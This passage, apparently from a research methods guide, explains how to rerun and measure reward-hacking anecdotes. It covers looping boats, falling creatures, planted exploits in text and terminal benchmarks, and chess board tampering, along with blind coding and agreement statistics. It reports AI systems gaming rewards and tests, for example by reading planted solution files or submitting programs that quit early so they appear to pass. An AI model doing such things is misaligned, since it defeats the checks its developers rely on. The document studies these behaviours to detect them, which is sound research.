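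GPT-5-mini's movement matches the 2017 exploit, but its score does not. Either perfect looping or perfect racing would earn 25 points in 50 steps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 24.07 and GPT-5-mini only 9.43, so GPT-5-mini did much worse on the reward it was supposedly exploiting. In the episode that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, the loop begins only after step 36. A boat that looped from the start would have a hidden score of about zero, so GPT-5-mini's 12.66 suggests that it also made some real progress. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's hidden score of 48.42 implies about one point per clockwise step, which would make 12.66 roughly a lap and a half.

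Another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, averaged −19.94 on the visible reward and −9.06 on the hidden one. A model that loses points on both measures hasn't gamed anything, though Çağatan and Zhao call this "a clear exploit". When they told it to complete laps, its hidden score rose to 21.96, so the low score was at least partly due to missing instructions. By contrast, the prompt for a second rebuild, in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), states the reward rule and tells the model to maximise reward over 20 steps. A model that oscillated there could have worked out the loop from the prompt, without trial and error.

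Çağatan and Zhao's trained models are a much better match, because they exploited the same loophole with the same movement as in 2017, and learned to do so by optimising the same reward. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning on smaller Qwen models, which had scored near the minimum before training, and the models converged on the back-and-forth loop. The two largest reached about 22 points of visible reward, with a hidden score near zero.

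Their explanation is less convincing. They argue that the models settle on the loop because they never try completing laps, which is the better policy. But laps are better only on the hidden score. The two strategies earn the same visible reward, so a model that had tried both would have no reason to prefer laps.

A patch could separate these explanations if it didn't change the task. Leike and colleagues observe that the boat's reward is not "potential shaped". A potential-shaped reward assigns each position a value and gives the agent the change in value when it moves, so moving back loses whatever moving forward gained. This would close the loophole, but if the values depended only on the boat's position, a full lap would also earn nothing, because it ends where it began.

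A narrower patch deducts 3 points whenever the boat leaves an arrow cell backwards. Lapping for 50 steps still earns 25 points, while going back and forth now loses 50. If models retrained on this version learned to lap, the tie in the original reward would probably explain the back-and-forth movement. If they kept going back and forth despite losing points, Çağatan and Zhao's explanation would look considerably stronger.

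## Writing the behavioural signature

A behavioural signature turns the chosen level of sameness into a rule that a program can apply. The program takes the log of one rollout, which lists the agent's positions, actions, events and score at each time step, and returns yes, no or undecidable. The researcher writes the rule before the rerun's first training run.

### Four conditions

Most signatures need four conditions:

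- **Gain:** the score rises above a stated baseline.
- **Failure:** the agent does not do the intended task.
- **Pattern:** the agent does the particular thing that the original report describes.
- **Duration:** it does so for long enough, or often enough, to make an accident unlikely.

The signature returns yes if all four conditions hold, no if at least one clearly fails, and undecidable otherwise. A boat that crosses the finish line therefore gets a no even if its target hits are missing from the log. The program should store the four answers separately, so that a reader who wants to drop one condition can recount without it.

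The criterion needs a behavioural signature because a candidate can meet the gain and failure conditions without carrying out the exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution. The fitness function compared each candidate's output with target output stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers. The peers met both conditions because their programs were broken but scored well, even though they had not deleted anything.

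A failure condition can also be too broad. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing can score lower on a gridworld's hidden performance function than one that reaches the goal unsafely, so a low score can't distinguish cheating from idleness. They also designed each function for a specific environment, and say that finding a general version is an open research question in most cases.

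Patterns of behaviour are often easy to count. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes coding agents that a language-model judge rewards for repeatedly fixing and retesting their code. An agent could mislead the judge by running the same test command over and over, so the training system penalises consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing. A signature with a similar rule should also check whether the code changed between tests, since an honest programmer may rerun a test too.

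Sometimes even a complete log can't show whether a system gamed its specification. Lehman and colleagues report an experiment in which evolved neural networks were supposed to learn which items were food and which were poison. The experimenters always alternated food and poison, and the networks evolved to alternate between eating and refusing. A network that had learned to tell the items apart would make the same choices, so the signature has to return "undecidable" for such a log, and the researcher needs an extra test with the items in random order.

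Other logs end too early to show whether the behaviour occurred. Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes a rebuilt version of Sims's system that saved computing time by abandoning creatures that had moved too little by the halfway point. It also stopped creatures whose simulated bodies blew apart. Researchers should report undecidable rollouts instead of dropping them. If 12 of 60 rollouts show the exploit, 42 do not and 6 are undecidable, the exploit rate is between 20 and 30 percent.

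### A signature for the boat race

The signature below is an illustrative construction for a game like CoastRunners. OpenAI published no such rule.

| Condition | Rule | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The boat never crosses the finish line | Line crossings, and an episode at least twice as long as a finishing boat needs |
| Pattern | During some stretch of the episode, the boat makes at least *k* repeat hits and stays inside a circle of radius *r* | The boat's position at each step, and the time and target of each hit |
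| Duration | That stretch covers at least half the episode | The length of the episode |
| Gain | The total score is higher than *B*, the best score of a boat that finishes normally | The score |

The number of repeat hits is the number of hits minus the number of different targets hit. A boat that knocks over three targets 15 times each makes 45 hits and 42 repeat hits.

Counting repeat hits alone would also flag boats that race normally over several laps, because they pass the same targets on each lap. The circle condition excludes those boats as long as *r* is small compared with the course.

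Targets repopulate and give points again, and a boat could exploit that loophole elsewhere on the course. The rule therefore doesn't require a lagoon, exactly three targets, fires or collisions, although OpenAI reported all of these. The log should still record the place and the number of targets for readers who want a stricter match.

Some edge cases need to be decided in advance. A boat stuck against the bank where a target keeps reappearing under its bow would meet every condition without circling. This counts as the same exploit only if the exploit is defined by the loophole rather than the movement. A boat that loops for most of the episode and then finishes the race doesn't meet the criterion, even if looping earned nearly all its points.

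The gain condition has to suit the game. In the gridworld boat race, stepping back and forth earns exactly as much as racing, so even a perfect exploiter would fail a rule that required a higher score than honest play. The baseline there should be an agent that moves at random.

### A signature for the falling creatures

Sims's fallers call for measurements of movement and energy. The signature below is also a construction, with provisional thresholds.

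The researcher simulates each creature for 20 seconds but scores only the first ten, as Sims did. Let *z*<sub>0</sub> be the starting height of the centre of mass and *z*<sub>1</sub> its average height over the last three seconds. The drop is *D* = *z*<sub>0</sub> − *z*<sub>1</sub>. The fall ends at time *t*\*, the last moment at which the centre of mass is more than *D*/10 above *z*<sub>1</sub>. Two more quantities describe the fall:

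- *q* is the horizontal distance that the centre of mass covers up to *t*\*, divided by the distance it covers in the whole 20 seconds.
- *W* is the energy that the creature's joints put into its motion up to *t*\*.

The signature returns yes if the creature meets all of these conditions:

- **Gain:** its average ground speed over ten seconds beats 95 percent of randomly generated creatures.
- **Pattern:** *D* is at least a quarter of *z*<sub>0</sub>, *q* is at least 0.8, and *W* is at most half of *MgD*, the energy released by the drop (*M* is the creature's mass and *g* the strength of gravity).
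- **Failure and duration:** for at least three seconds after *t*\*, it moves at less than a tenth of its average speed during the fall.

The condition on *q* excludes creatures that fall and then creep. Suppose a creature falls one metre forward in one second, then creeps at 5 cm per second for the other 19. The creeping is slow enough to count as still, but it covers 0.95 metres. The creature's *q* is only about 0.51, so the signature returns no.

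Because *t*\* is the end of the last descent, a creature that somersaults twice before coming to rest still counts as a faller. A creature that somersaults by pushing off with its joints will have a large *W*, so it will not count as a faller.

Taylor and Massey's creatures show why the energy and height conditions matter. Some of their swimmers gave one push at the start and drifted to a halt. Other creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass without any travel. A rule based only on early movement followed by stillness could misclassify both as fallers, even though the swimmers don't fall and the unfolding creatures get their movement from their joints.

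In some runs, Taylor and Massey scored a creature by the distance moved by whichever body part had moved least. A pole that topples about its foot scores low on this measure, because the foot hardly moves. But a somersaulting creature moves all its parts, so it would still count as a success.

The gain from falling also depends on the length of the scored period. A two-metre pole that topples moves its centre of mass about one metre sideways, which gives an average speed of 0.1 metres per second over ten seconds but only 0.02 over 50. Taylor and Massey used periods between those two lengths. A rerun with a longer period than Sims's would lower the score for falling, so a lack of fallers would be weak evidence about his experiment.

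### Setting thresholds before the rerun

A researcher who chooses *k* after watching 60 trained boats can often get whatever exploit rate they hoped for. They can instead choose it from agents whose behaviour they already know:

- A random agent shows what happens by chance.
- An agent that does the task as intended shows what honest success looks like.
- A positive control is a scripted agent that performs the exploit on purpose.

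For the boat race, the positive control steers in a circle through a group of targets. For the fallers, it can be a slightly tilted rigid pole.

The positive control tests the environment as well as the signature. If the scripted boat loops perfectly but can't beat *B*, the rebuilt game may not contain the exploit, and a rerun that finds no looping would then be uninformative. The script may also be bad, so the researcher should try to improve it before concluding that the exploit is missing.

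A learned exploit is usually messier than a scripted one. OpenAI's boat outscored human players even though it crashed and caught fire. The researcher should include noisy versions of the positive control, for example by replacing a fifth of the script's actions with random ones. Otherwise, the threshold may be so strict that only perfect circles meet it.

A researcher can get an honest agent by rewarding the true aim directly. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), ten agents each trained for 500,000 steps on the gridworld boat race, using the hidden score instead of the visible reward. All ten ended up circling the track as intended. In a CoastRunners-like game, the researcher could similarly reward progress round the course. For the fallers, the researcher could evolve creatures with Sims's settling period in place.

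Suppose, with invented numbers, that random boats make at most 4 repeat hits in a qualifying stretch, finishing boats make at most 2, and the clumsiest scripted looper makes 30. Any *k* from 5 to 30 separates the looper from the others. The researcher might choose 12 as the main threshold and also report results for 6 and 24. If the ranges overlapped, the rule could label rollouts in the overlap undecidable and leave them to human coders.

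In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) show how much a threshold can matter. They trained a language model with a judge that gave a known bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They tracked two smoothed measures, the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers that contained the feature, and dated the start of hacking to the first training step at which both passed their thresholds. They specified 12 pairs of thresholds in advance and reported the earliest and latest starting steps that these produced.

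In one run, all 12 pairs gave a start between steps 91 and 95. In another, where a three-part format earned the bonus, the start ranged from step 301 to step 443 because the model adopted the format gradually. Researchers can report a rerun's exploit rate the same way, as a range across pairs. The exact choice of *k* and *r* hardly matters if the rate stays near 30 percent for every reasonable pair, but a single figure would be misleading if the rate ranges from 5 to 60 percent.

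Wang and colleagues also excluded ordinary three-item lists from their format rule, since honest answers contain them too. The agent that does the task as intended helps to find such cases, because any condition it often satisfies is probably a normal part of the task.

Even a carefully written signature will misclassify some rollouts. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) reports results for automatic detectors run on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments. Their precision was 78.4 percent and their recall 81.7 percent, so about one flag in five was a false alarm and they missed nearly one hack in five. These figures won't apply to another experiment, because precision falls when the behaviour is rarer. A signature that wrongly flags one honest rollout in 50 will produce an exploit rate of 2 percent even if no agent uses the exploit.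 The researcher should therefore measure false alarms on rollouts of the honest agent that were not used to choose the thresholds.

### Keeping the signature apart from the score

A signature that depends mostly on the score will flag any agent that plays well. In the gridworld boat race, the ten honest agents had episodes of up to 200 steps, enough for 25 laps at 4 points each, or 100 points of visible reward. An agent that steps back and forth over one arrow for 200 steps also earns 100 points. A rule that flagged every score above 90 would catch this agent and all ten honest agents.

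In CoastRunners, a rule based on the agent's 20 percent margin over human players might also flag an expert who finishes the race and hits many targets on the way.

Including the score in the signature also makes some claims impossible to test. If only boats that beat *B* count as exploiters, every exploiter will outscore a normal finish by definition. To test OpenAI's claim that looping scores higher than finishing, the researcher has to select boats by the failure, pattern and duration conditions alone and then compare their scores with *B*. The comparison may also reveal boats that loop too clumsily to beat *B*. This is another reason to store the four answers separately, since a single combined answer would not distinguish these boats from those that fail the other conditions.

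### Exploits planted in advance

Detection is much easier when the experimenter has built the exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with text games for language models. In its benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, released in May 2026, each model can use a small mock file system while it plays. The researchers planted solution files and deliberately buggy game code there. In Wordle, for example, the game fills up a guess that is too short with the correct letters. In two-player games, a model can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

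For each planted exploit, Roth and colleagues define a predicate *h*(obs, *a*) that equals 1 if action *a* after observation obs triggers the exploit and 0 otherwise. A game counts as hacked if any action in it triggers any planted exploit. A trajectory is a series of games in which the model remembers the earlier ones, and it counts as hacked if any of its games does.

Across 12 models, the average hack rate was 17.2 percent of trajectories, ranging from 3.8 percent for inserting text to 34.8 percent for the bugs. Each trajectory in this comparison contained three games, so the rate depends on whether trajectories or games are counted. If 20 percent of trajectories contain a hack, the share of hacked games could be anywhere from about 7 percent, if each of those trajectories has one hacked game, to 20 percent, if all three games are hacked.

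Planting the exploits makes detection much easier, because nobody has to watch rollouts or set thresholds for circling, and the same kind of rule works across many games. But *h* covers only the pattern condition. Reading a solution file counts as a hack whether or not the model then wins, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident.

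*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 programming and terminal tasks, with file watchers that record any access to planted solutions and tests. In one run without a warning against hacking, Claude Opus 5 read a test file containing the solution, told the user so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without it. This counts as a hack, just as secret copying does.

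The watchers detect only the exploits that the researchers planted, so the reported rates are lower bounds on all reward hacking. The ranking of models also depends on the exploit, so a model's rate for one exploit is poor evidence of its rate for another. Of four models compared on several benchmarks, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the planted files but least often on ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass the tests only by violating the task's specification.

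The method doesn't transfer directly to an old anecdote. Roth, Samanta and colleagues assume a base environment without bugs and know in advance which actions trigger their exploits. A rerun concerns a flaw that nobody planted, and the researcher must work out the trigger from the original report. Many exploits in old anecdotes also have no single trigger. In the gridworld boat race, a boat racing as intended and one exploiting the reward enter an arrow cell with the same action, and only the sequence of moves distinguishes them.

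The method works better if the exploit passes through an identifiable point in the code. In Robert Feldt's aircraft-braking experiment, the simulator could record every time the force became too large to store. That would give a clean pattern condition, but the researcher would still need the other conditions to exclude harmless or accidental overflows. Planting an old exploit in a new game would show whether agents find that loophole there, not whether the original environment contained it.

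### When only a video or a fitness curve survives

The original experimenters rarely kept the kind of log needed to write a signature. For Sims's fallers, Lehman and colleagues provide a video and a picture of one creature at successive moments of its fall. From these, a researcher can measure how far the creature drops and how far it moves horizontally, in units of its own length, but can't calculate the energy from its joints or compare its speed with that of random creatures.

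The researcher can write a second, reduced signature that uses only what a video shows, with visible bending at the joints standing in for *W*, for example. The researcher then makes videos of the random, honest and scripted agents and checks how often the reduced signature agrees with the full one. If the two signatures nearly always agree, a label based on the old video deserves some trust.

The researcher can also test the signature on the old video. If it returns no for the creature that made the exploit famous, it is probably too strict, and they should correct it before the rerun. But fitting it too closely to that one clip could make it miss other fallers, which may look quite different.

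A fitness curve can support only the gain condition. Peter Krcah had to watch his high-scoring jumpers to discover that they were cheating. A sudden rise in the curve can suggest where to look. In the GenProg case, many perfect scores appeared at once after several generations, so someone rerunning it should save the candidates from just before and just after such a jump. But an honest discovery can also cause a jump, and an exploit that develops gradually may cause none. A curve is stronger evidence when it rises above the highest score that honest play can reach, because the agent must then have exploited something, though the curve can't show what.

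The experimenters may still have more material. For *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection, Dharna, Lu and colleagues gathered 26 anecdotes from across machine learning and in some cases contacted the original researchers for new details. Someone planning a rerun can also ask for uncut footage, old logs or a saved copy of the agent. The saved agent would be the most valuable if its environment still runs, because the researcher could replay it, record a complete log and apply the full signature to the original behaviour.

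## Coding rollouts blind

A program can count target hits more reliably than a person, so a rollout with a complete log and a clear signature needs no human judge. People have to judge the rollouts that the signature marks "undecidable" and those for which only video survives. They also have to judge exploits that are hard to express in measurements, such as the wall-climbing wiggle of the NERO robots if the researcher can't say in numbers how it differs from ordinary stumbling. Even where the signature works, people should check a random sample of its results, including the clear-cut ones.

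The coders, the people or models who label the rollouts, should work blind, without knowing the condition, the score or the hoped-for result.

### Evidence that expectations change labels

Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of expectations by having veterinary students score the same behaviour twice, once from an original recording and once from a copy altered slightly so that nobody would recognise it. The students received true background information for one version and false information for the other. They scored pigs as friendlier when they believed that breeders had selected the animals for social behaviour, cattle as panting more when they believed that the day was 5 °C hotter than it was, and hens as happier when they believed that the farm was organic. The size of the effect for hens was related to each student's opinion of organic farming.

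Expectations don't always have this effect. *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments* reports a similar test, in which workshop participants scored the reflexes of flatfish from clips stamped with the time each fish had spent out of water. Participants who expected air exposure to weaken the reflexes did not give lower scores when the stamp overstated that time by 15 or 30 minutes.

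The difference may come from how clear the behaviour is. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar (2013), in *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, name four conditions that make observations prone to bias: a poorly defined variable, a subject that is hard to see, a need for subjective judgement, and an observer with an interest in the result. Observing whether a robot wiggled or stumbled could meet all four conditions, while observing whether a boat crossed the finish line meets at most the last.

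Observers' expectations can bias counts too. *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias* (Keaney, Jones and Mulder, 2024) describes a test in which students watched a 62-second video of about 200 pigeons. An email the day before had told half the students that the birds were nearly starving and the other half that they were overfed. Each student estimated the share of the flock that was feeding, then chose two pigeons and counted their pecks. The researchers had expected more bias in the estimates, but found bias only in the counts. Students who expected hungry birds recorded 11.4 pecks a minute, and those who expected well-fed birds recorded about 4 fewer. Randomly chosen pigeons averaged only 1.3 pecks a minute.

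Much of the error came from the choice of pigeon. Only 16 of the students' 162 counts were of a bird that never fed, compared with 12 of 35 randomly chosen birds. A researcher who picks interesting rollouts for the coders can introduce the same error before any coding starts, and should instead select rollouts with a random number generator.

However, this experiment is weaker evidence about expectations than it first appears. Of the 81 students, 24 reported expecting the opposite of what their email had said, and the bias shows up only when students are grouped by what they reported. The groups sent the two randomly assigned emails differed by 1.6 pecks a minute, with an interval that easily includes zero. The students apparently reported their expectations after counting, so some may have decided that the birds were hungry because they had just watched one eat.

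In *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, Holman, Head and colleagues (2015) matched published blind experiments in evolutionary biology with similar non-blind ones and extracted the effect sizes blind. In 53 of the 83 usable pairs, the non-blind experiment reported the larger effect. Non-blind effects were about 27 percent larger on average, but the confidence interval runs from almost no difference to nearly twice that estimate. In a search of thousands of other papers, the non-blind ones had a higher share of significant results, but their exactly reported p-values were no lower.

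Nobody assigned these experiments to be blind or not, so the two groups may differ in other ways, such as sample size. Clinical trials in which blind and non-blind assessors judged the same patients avoid this problem. Holman and colleagues cite three meta-analyses of such trials, which estimated the exaggeration by non-blind assessors at 27, 36 and 68 percent. These figures can't be used to correct an exploit rate, but they are a strong reason not to let the person who hopes for a result label the rollouts.

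### What Nim's observers missed

Blinding coders doesn't help if they are watching the wrong thing. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) analysed more than 19,000 sign combinations by the chimpanzee Nim, which his teachers had whispered into a cassette recorder during their sessions. The teachers' reports agreed with an independent observer's transcripts 77 to 94 percent of the time, and they seemed to show word order. For example, Nim put "more" before another sign more often than after it, and a simple habit of putting certain signs first could not explain this.

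The team then transcribed three and a half hours of videotape from nine sessions, including the teachers' signs as well as Nim's. Eighty-seven percent of Nim's utterances directly followed a teacher's, compared with 69 percent for young children talking with adults. Of the utterances by Nim that followed a teacher's, 39 percent only repeated some or all of the teacher's signs. Children at a similar stage repeated adults in 18 percent of all their utterances.

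The many expert observers fluent in sign language had also missed the prompting. In *Project Nim*, Terrace recalls watching one video at least a dozen times before he saw that the teacher made Nim's signs about a quarter of a second before Nim did. Until then he had kept his eyes on Nim's hands, because he thought they were making history.

The observers could agree with the teachers because both recorded Nim's signs but not what prompted them. A codebook, the written instructions and examples coders use to assign labels, therefore has to direct attention to the agent's surroundings as well as the agent. Someone coding a somersaulting creature should watch its joints and its contact with the ground, and the clip should show the whole scene.

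### Writing the codebook

The codebook needs clear positive and negative examples, but borderline examples take most of the work. The table below shows an illustrative codebook for coders who have only video of Sims's fallers.

| What the clip shows | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A tall, rigid body tips over once and lies still | Yes | The fall supplies all the movement |
| A tall body falls, turns over twice with its joints stiff, and comes to rest | Yes, with the note "somersault" | The fall still supplies the movement |
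| A body turns over again and again, straightening a joint against the ground each time | No | The joints supply the movement |
| A tall body falls, then drags itself along for the rest of the clip | No | It goes on travelling |
| A tall body falls while a small limb twitches in the air | Borderline: yes | The limb pushes against nothing |
| The clip ends while the body is still rolling | Undecidable | Nobody can see whether it comes to rest |

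The examples should come from pilot runs and scripted agents, never from the rollouts that the coders will label.

Some borderline rules will be arbitrary. When Nim signed "Nim banana" as a teacher held up a banana, he might have been naming himself as the eater, the receiver or the owner. Terrace and colleagues admit settling such cases by "somewhat arbitrary rules". Even so, pairs of teachers who interpreted the same 1,262 two-sign combinations agreed on only 57 percent. An arbitrary rule does little harm if the researcher writes it down in advance, applies it to every clip and reports how the result would change under the opposite rule.

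Coders then practise. In *Development and Validation of a Test for the Classification of Horses as Broken or Unbroken*, an experienced veterinarian trained three students on 30 videos for about 15 days, until their agreement on each score passed a set level. The veterinarian was also the fourth coder, so some of that agreement comes from the students learning one person's habits. A researcher can reduce this problem by training coders from the written codebook, and revising it wherever they misread it, before showing them any real clips.

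### Preparing the clips

Somebody who won't be coding should prepare the clips and keep the key. In the horse study, an author who took no part in the scoring renamed all the videos with numbers. For a rerun, this person should also remove the score, seed, configuration and date from the file name and the picture. CoastRunners displays the score on screen, so the score needs a black rectangle over it. Clips should have the same length, camera angle and frame rate, because a difference in any of these can reveal which version of the environment produced a clip.

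The preparer then mixes in decoys, which are clips of agents whose behaviour is already known. Some show the positive control, including its clumsier versions, and others show honest agents. Without decoys, every clip would show a suspected cheat, and coders who knew this would look for cheating. The preparer can also use the decoys to measure how often coders make mistakes. A few clips can appear twice, mirrored the second time, to test whether each coder is consistent.

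Each coder gets the clips in a different random order. If all the clips from one condition came last, a coder's growing tiredness or leniency would look like a difference between conditions.

Two coders label every clip without discussing them until both have finished. The researcher decides beforehand what happens when they disagree. For example, a third blind coder could watch the disputed clips, mixed with undisputed ones so that the coder can't tell which are which, and the majority label would stand. A clip without a majority would remain undecidable. A researcher who hopes for a particular result should not cast the deciding votes. If both coders say yes to 8 clips in 100 and disagree about another 8, those votes can set the exploit rate anywhere from 8 to 16 percent.

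### What cannot be hidden

Sometimes the rollout itself shows which condition it came from. Creatures in Sims's patched simulation start slumped on the ground, while those in the original start upright. Hiding this difference would mean cutting out the fall, which the coders need to see.

*EthoCRED*, a framework for evaluating studies of how chemicals affect animal behaviour, does not automatically rate a study unreliable when blinding was impossible because the observer could perceive the treatment. The researcher can still hide everything else from the observer. In *Sex-specific discrimination of familiar and unfamiliar mates in the Tokay gecko*, observers did not know which scent a gecko was smelling, but they could recognise the individual animal. A second observer scored 80 of the 280 trials, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated. This agreement rules out careless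 scoring, but not a bias that both observers shared, since the second could also recognise the geckos.

A better remedy is to ask a narrower question. Coders who can see that a creature started upright may still be able to say reliably whether it was moving in the last three seconds. *Opinion of applied ethologists on expectation bias* (Tuyttens, Stadig and colleagues, 2016) discusses two other techniques. In sequential unblinding, coders commit to a label before they receive more information. For example, a coder could judge the end of a clip before seeing the beginning. The second technique is to balance coders with opposite expectations across the conditions, so that their biases roughly cancel out. Before a workshop on the subject, the applied ethologists surveyed rated blinding highest for effectiveness. They also thought that bias affected their own research less than their colleagues',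 which is a good reason not to rely on self-assessment.

After coding, the researcher should ask the coders to guess each clip's condition and what result the researcher wanted. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. If they guess well, the report should give their success rate. Under the ARRIVE 2.0 guidelines, which *Reporting animal research* explains, authors should state who knew the group assignments during allocation, the experiment, outcome assessment and analysis. The report on a rerun can give the same information for each of these stages.

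### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is misleading when the exploit is rare. Suppose one coder labels every clip "no" without watching, and the other finds the exploit in 12 of 100 clips. They still agree on 88 percent of the clips.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random, at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, which is what the lazy coder gets.

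Suppose that two coders who do watch both say yes to 8 of 100 rollouts and no to 84. They disagree on the other 8, and each says yes to 4 of them. Observed agreement is 0.92. Each coder says yes to 12 rollouts in total, so chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.79. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.62.

This is much less impressive than 92 percent, and it would have fallen short of the 0.75 that the horse researchers required of their trainees. It is low because at least one coder saw the exploit in 16 rollouts, and they agreed on only half of those. If the exploit had been common, with both coders marking yes on 46 rollouts, both marking no on 46, and the same 8 disagreements, kappa would have been 0.84.

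Because kappa depends on how common the behaviour is, the researcher should publish the four counts next to it. The estimate is also rough, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.37 to 0.87 in the first example, using a standard approximation. The researcher has to calculate kappa from the labels assigned before adjudication, since adjudication guarantees agreement.

A high kappa shows that the coders apply the codebook in the same way, but the decoys are needed to check whether their labels are right.

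### Correcting for coder error

Coders make two kinds of mistakes. Their sensitivity is the share of true exploits that they label yes, and their specificity is the share of other rollouts that they label no. If *p* is the true exploit rate, the rate they report will on average be

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts the exploits they catch and the second counts false alarms. Solving for *p* gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

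true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If coders with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 label 10 percent of rollouts as exploits, the corrected rate is 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9 percent. In 1,000 rollouts, about 59 would contain the exploit, and the coders would catch 53 of them. They would also flag 47 of the 941 honest rollouts, so nearly half of their exploit labels would be wrong.

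If the same coders report 5 percent, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would produce that many yeses. An observed rate below 5 percent makes the corrected rate negative, and the researcher should report it as zero. Some of the flagged clips may still be correct, and one unmistakable clip is enough to show that the exploit occurs, even if the coders' labels can't be used to estimate how often.

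When an exploit is rare, the estimate of its rate depends almost entirely on the specificity, which a handful of decoys won't measure well. If the figure of 0.95 comes from 5 false alarms on 100 honest clips, the true false-alarm rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. With the other numbers fixed, an observed exploit rate of 10 percent would then be compatible with a true exploit rate anywhere from zero to about 9 percent. If the figure came from 50 false alarms on 1,000 honest clips, the range for the true exploit rate would shrink to roughly 4 to 7 percent.

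The correction also assumes that coders err as often on real clips as on decoys. Learned exploits are messier than scripted ones, so coders may catch 90 percent of the scripted exploits but only 70 percent of the learned ones. The true rate in the example would then be 7.7 percent instead of 5.9. The decoys should therefore include messy exploits. They should also go through the whole procedure, including adjudication, because the correction applies to the final labels.

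### Language models as coders

Labelling a thousand honest clips is a lot of work for two people, and researchers increasingly have language models do it, particularly when the rollouts are text. A model coder needs blinding as much as a person does. Its prompt should contain the codebook and the clip, but not the score, the condition or the story the rerun is testing. Two copies of one model don't count as independent coders, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

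The researcher measures the model's errors by comparing its labels with those of blind human coders, who must not see the model's labels first. The measured error depends heavily on how the researcher chooses rollouts for this comparison. Suppose a model labels 10,000 rollouts and flags 1,000 as exploits. The coders check 200 of the flagged rollouts and confirm 120. They also check 200 of the other 9,000 and find 4 exploits the model missed.

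Each unflagged rollout among the 400 checked represents 45 rollouts, and each flagged one represents 5. After weighting for this, the model caught about 600 exploits and missed about 180, a sensitivity of 77 percent. Pooling the checked rollouts without weights would give 120 out of 124, or 97 percent. The weighted estimate of the exploit rate is 7.8 percent, while the model's labels give 10 percent.

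Such a check applies only to one combination of model, prompt and answer format. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research report on a small programming agent, gives an idea of how much the set-up can matter. Qwen3.5-4B's success rate on the same programming benchmark was 8.3 percent through one interface and 37.2 percent through another. In the first, about 96 percent of attempts reached the turn limit, often without submitting anything. A much larger model scored 66.5 percent in both. Labelling is a different task, but a small model could fail in the same way, giving an invalid answer for reasons unrelated to the clip. Counting invalid answers as "no" would hide this, so the researcher should count them separately.

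### Coding what the system did

Unlike boats and falling creatures, language models may write about an exploit as well as carry it out, which creates a problem for coding. For example, a programming task might have a flaw that makes a program appear to pass its tests if it quits early. One model might write in its reasoning that it could quit early but that this would be cheating, and then solve the task properly. Another might describe an ordinary solution but submit a program that quits early. A search for words about quitting would flag only the first model, even though only the second cheated.

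The label should therefore depend on what the submitted program does, which the researcher can check by running it. A separate label should record whether the reasoning mentions the exploit. With both labels, a reader can see how many models considered the exploit and rejected it, how many used it openly, and how many used it without mentioning it. The coders who label the program's behavior shouldn't see the reasoning, since a confident explanation could sway them.

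The dispute over the 2025 chess study is partly about this. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the study counted unexpected moves as hacks. That definition has some merit, because an opponent's weakness can be a loophole, and a definition limited to tampering with files would miss a model that had found one. But a coder can't tell from an odd move whether it was a trick or a blunder.

A codebook could give the two behaviours separate labels. Changing the stored position by any means other than a legal move would count as a hack. A strange but legal move would get its own label and count only if a further test showed that it exploited the engine. For instance, the researcher could replay the position many times and check whether the engine did worse against that move than against moves another strong engine rated equally good. Publishing both rates would let readers on either side of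 the dispute use the data.

A transcript can also reveal its condition, as in the chess games. Summerfield and colleagues note that the models hacked especially when told in the prompt that normal play could not win. A coder who reads that statement will expect hacking, so the preparer should cut it and any later passage where the model repeats it.

Finally, an attempt at an exploit may fail. A model may try to rewrite the board and get an error message, or a boat may loop too clumsily to outscore a normal finish. Checking only the outcome would miss both. During FrogNano's training, for example, Kim and colleagues judged each attempt by whether the final code passed hidden tests, which shows whether a solution worked but not how the agent reached it. Coders should record only whether the agent carried out the behaviour, and a program can then determine from the score whether the exploit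 worked. The 74 percent figure for o3 in the chess study is likewise a rate of attempts, not of wins by cheating. Leaving the outcome to a program also keeps the coders blind, since they would need to know the score to judge whether an exploit worked.

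## Estimating how often the exploit occurs across seeds

Once every rollout has a label, dividing the number of exploits by the number of rollouts gives the exploit rate per rollout. But most questions about an anecdote are about how often training under a given configuration produces an agent that uses the exploit.

### Rollouts, agents and training runs

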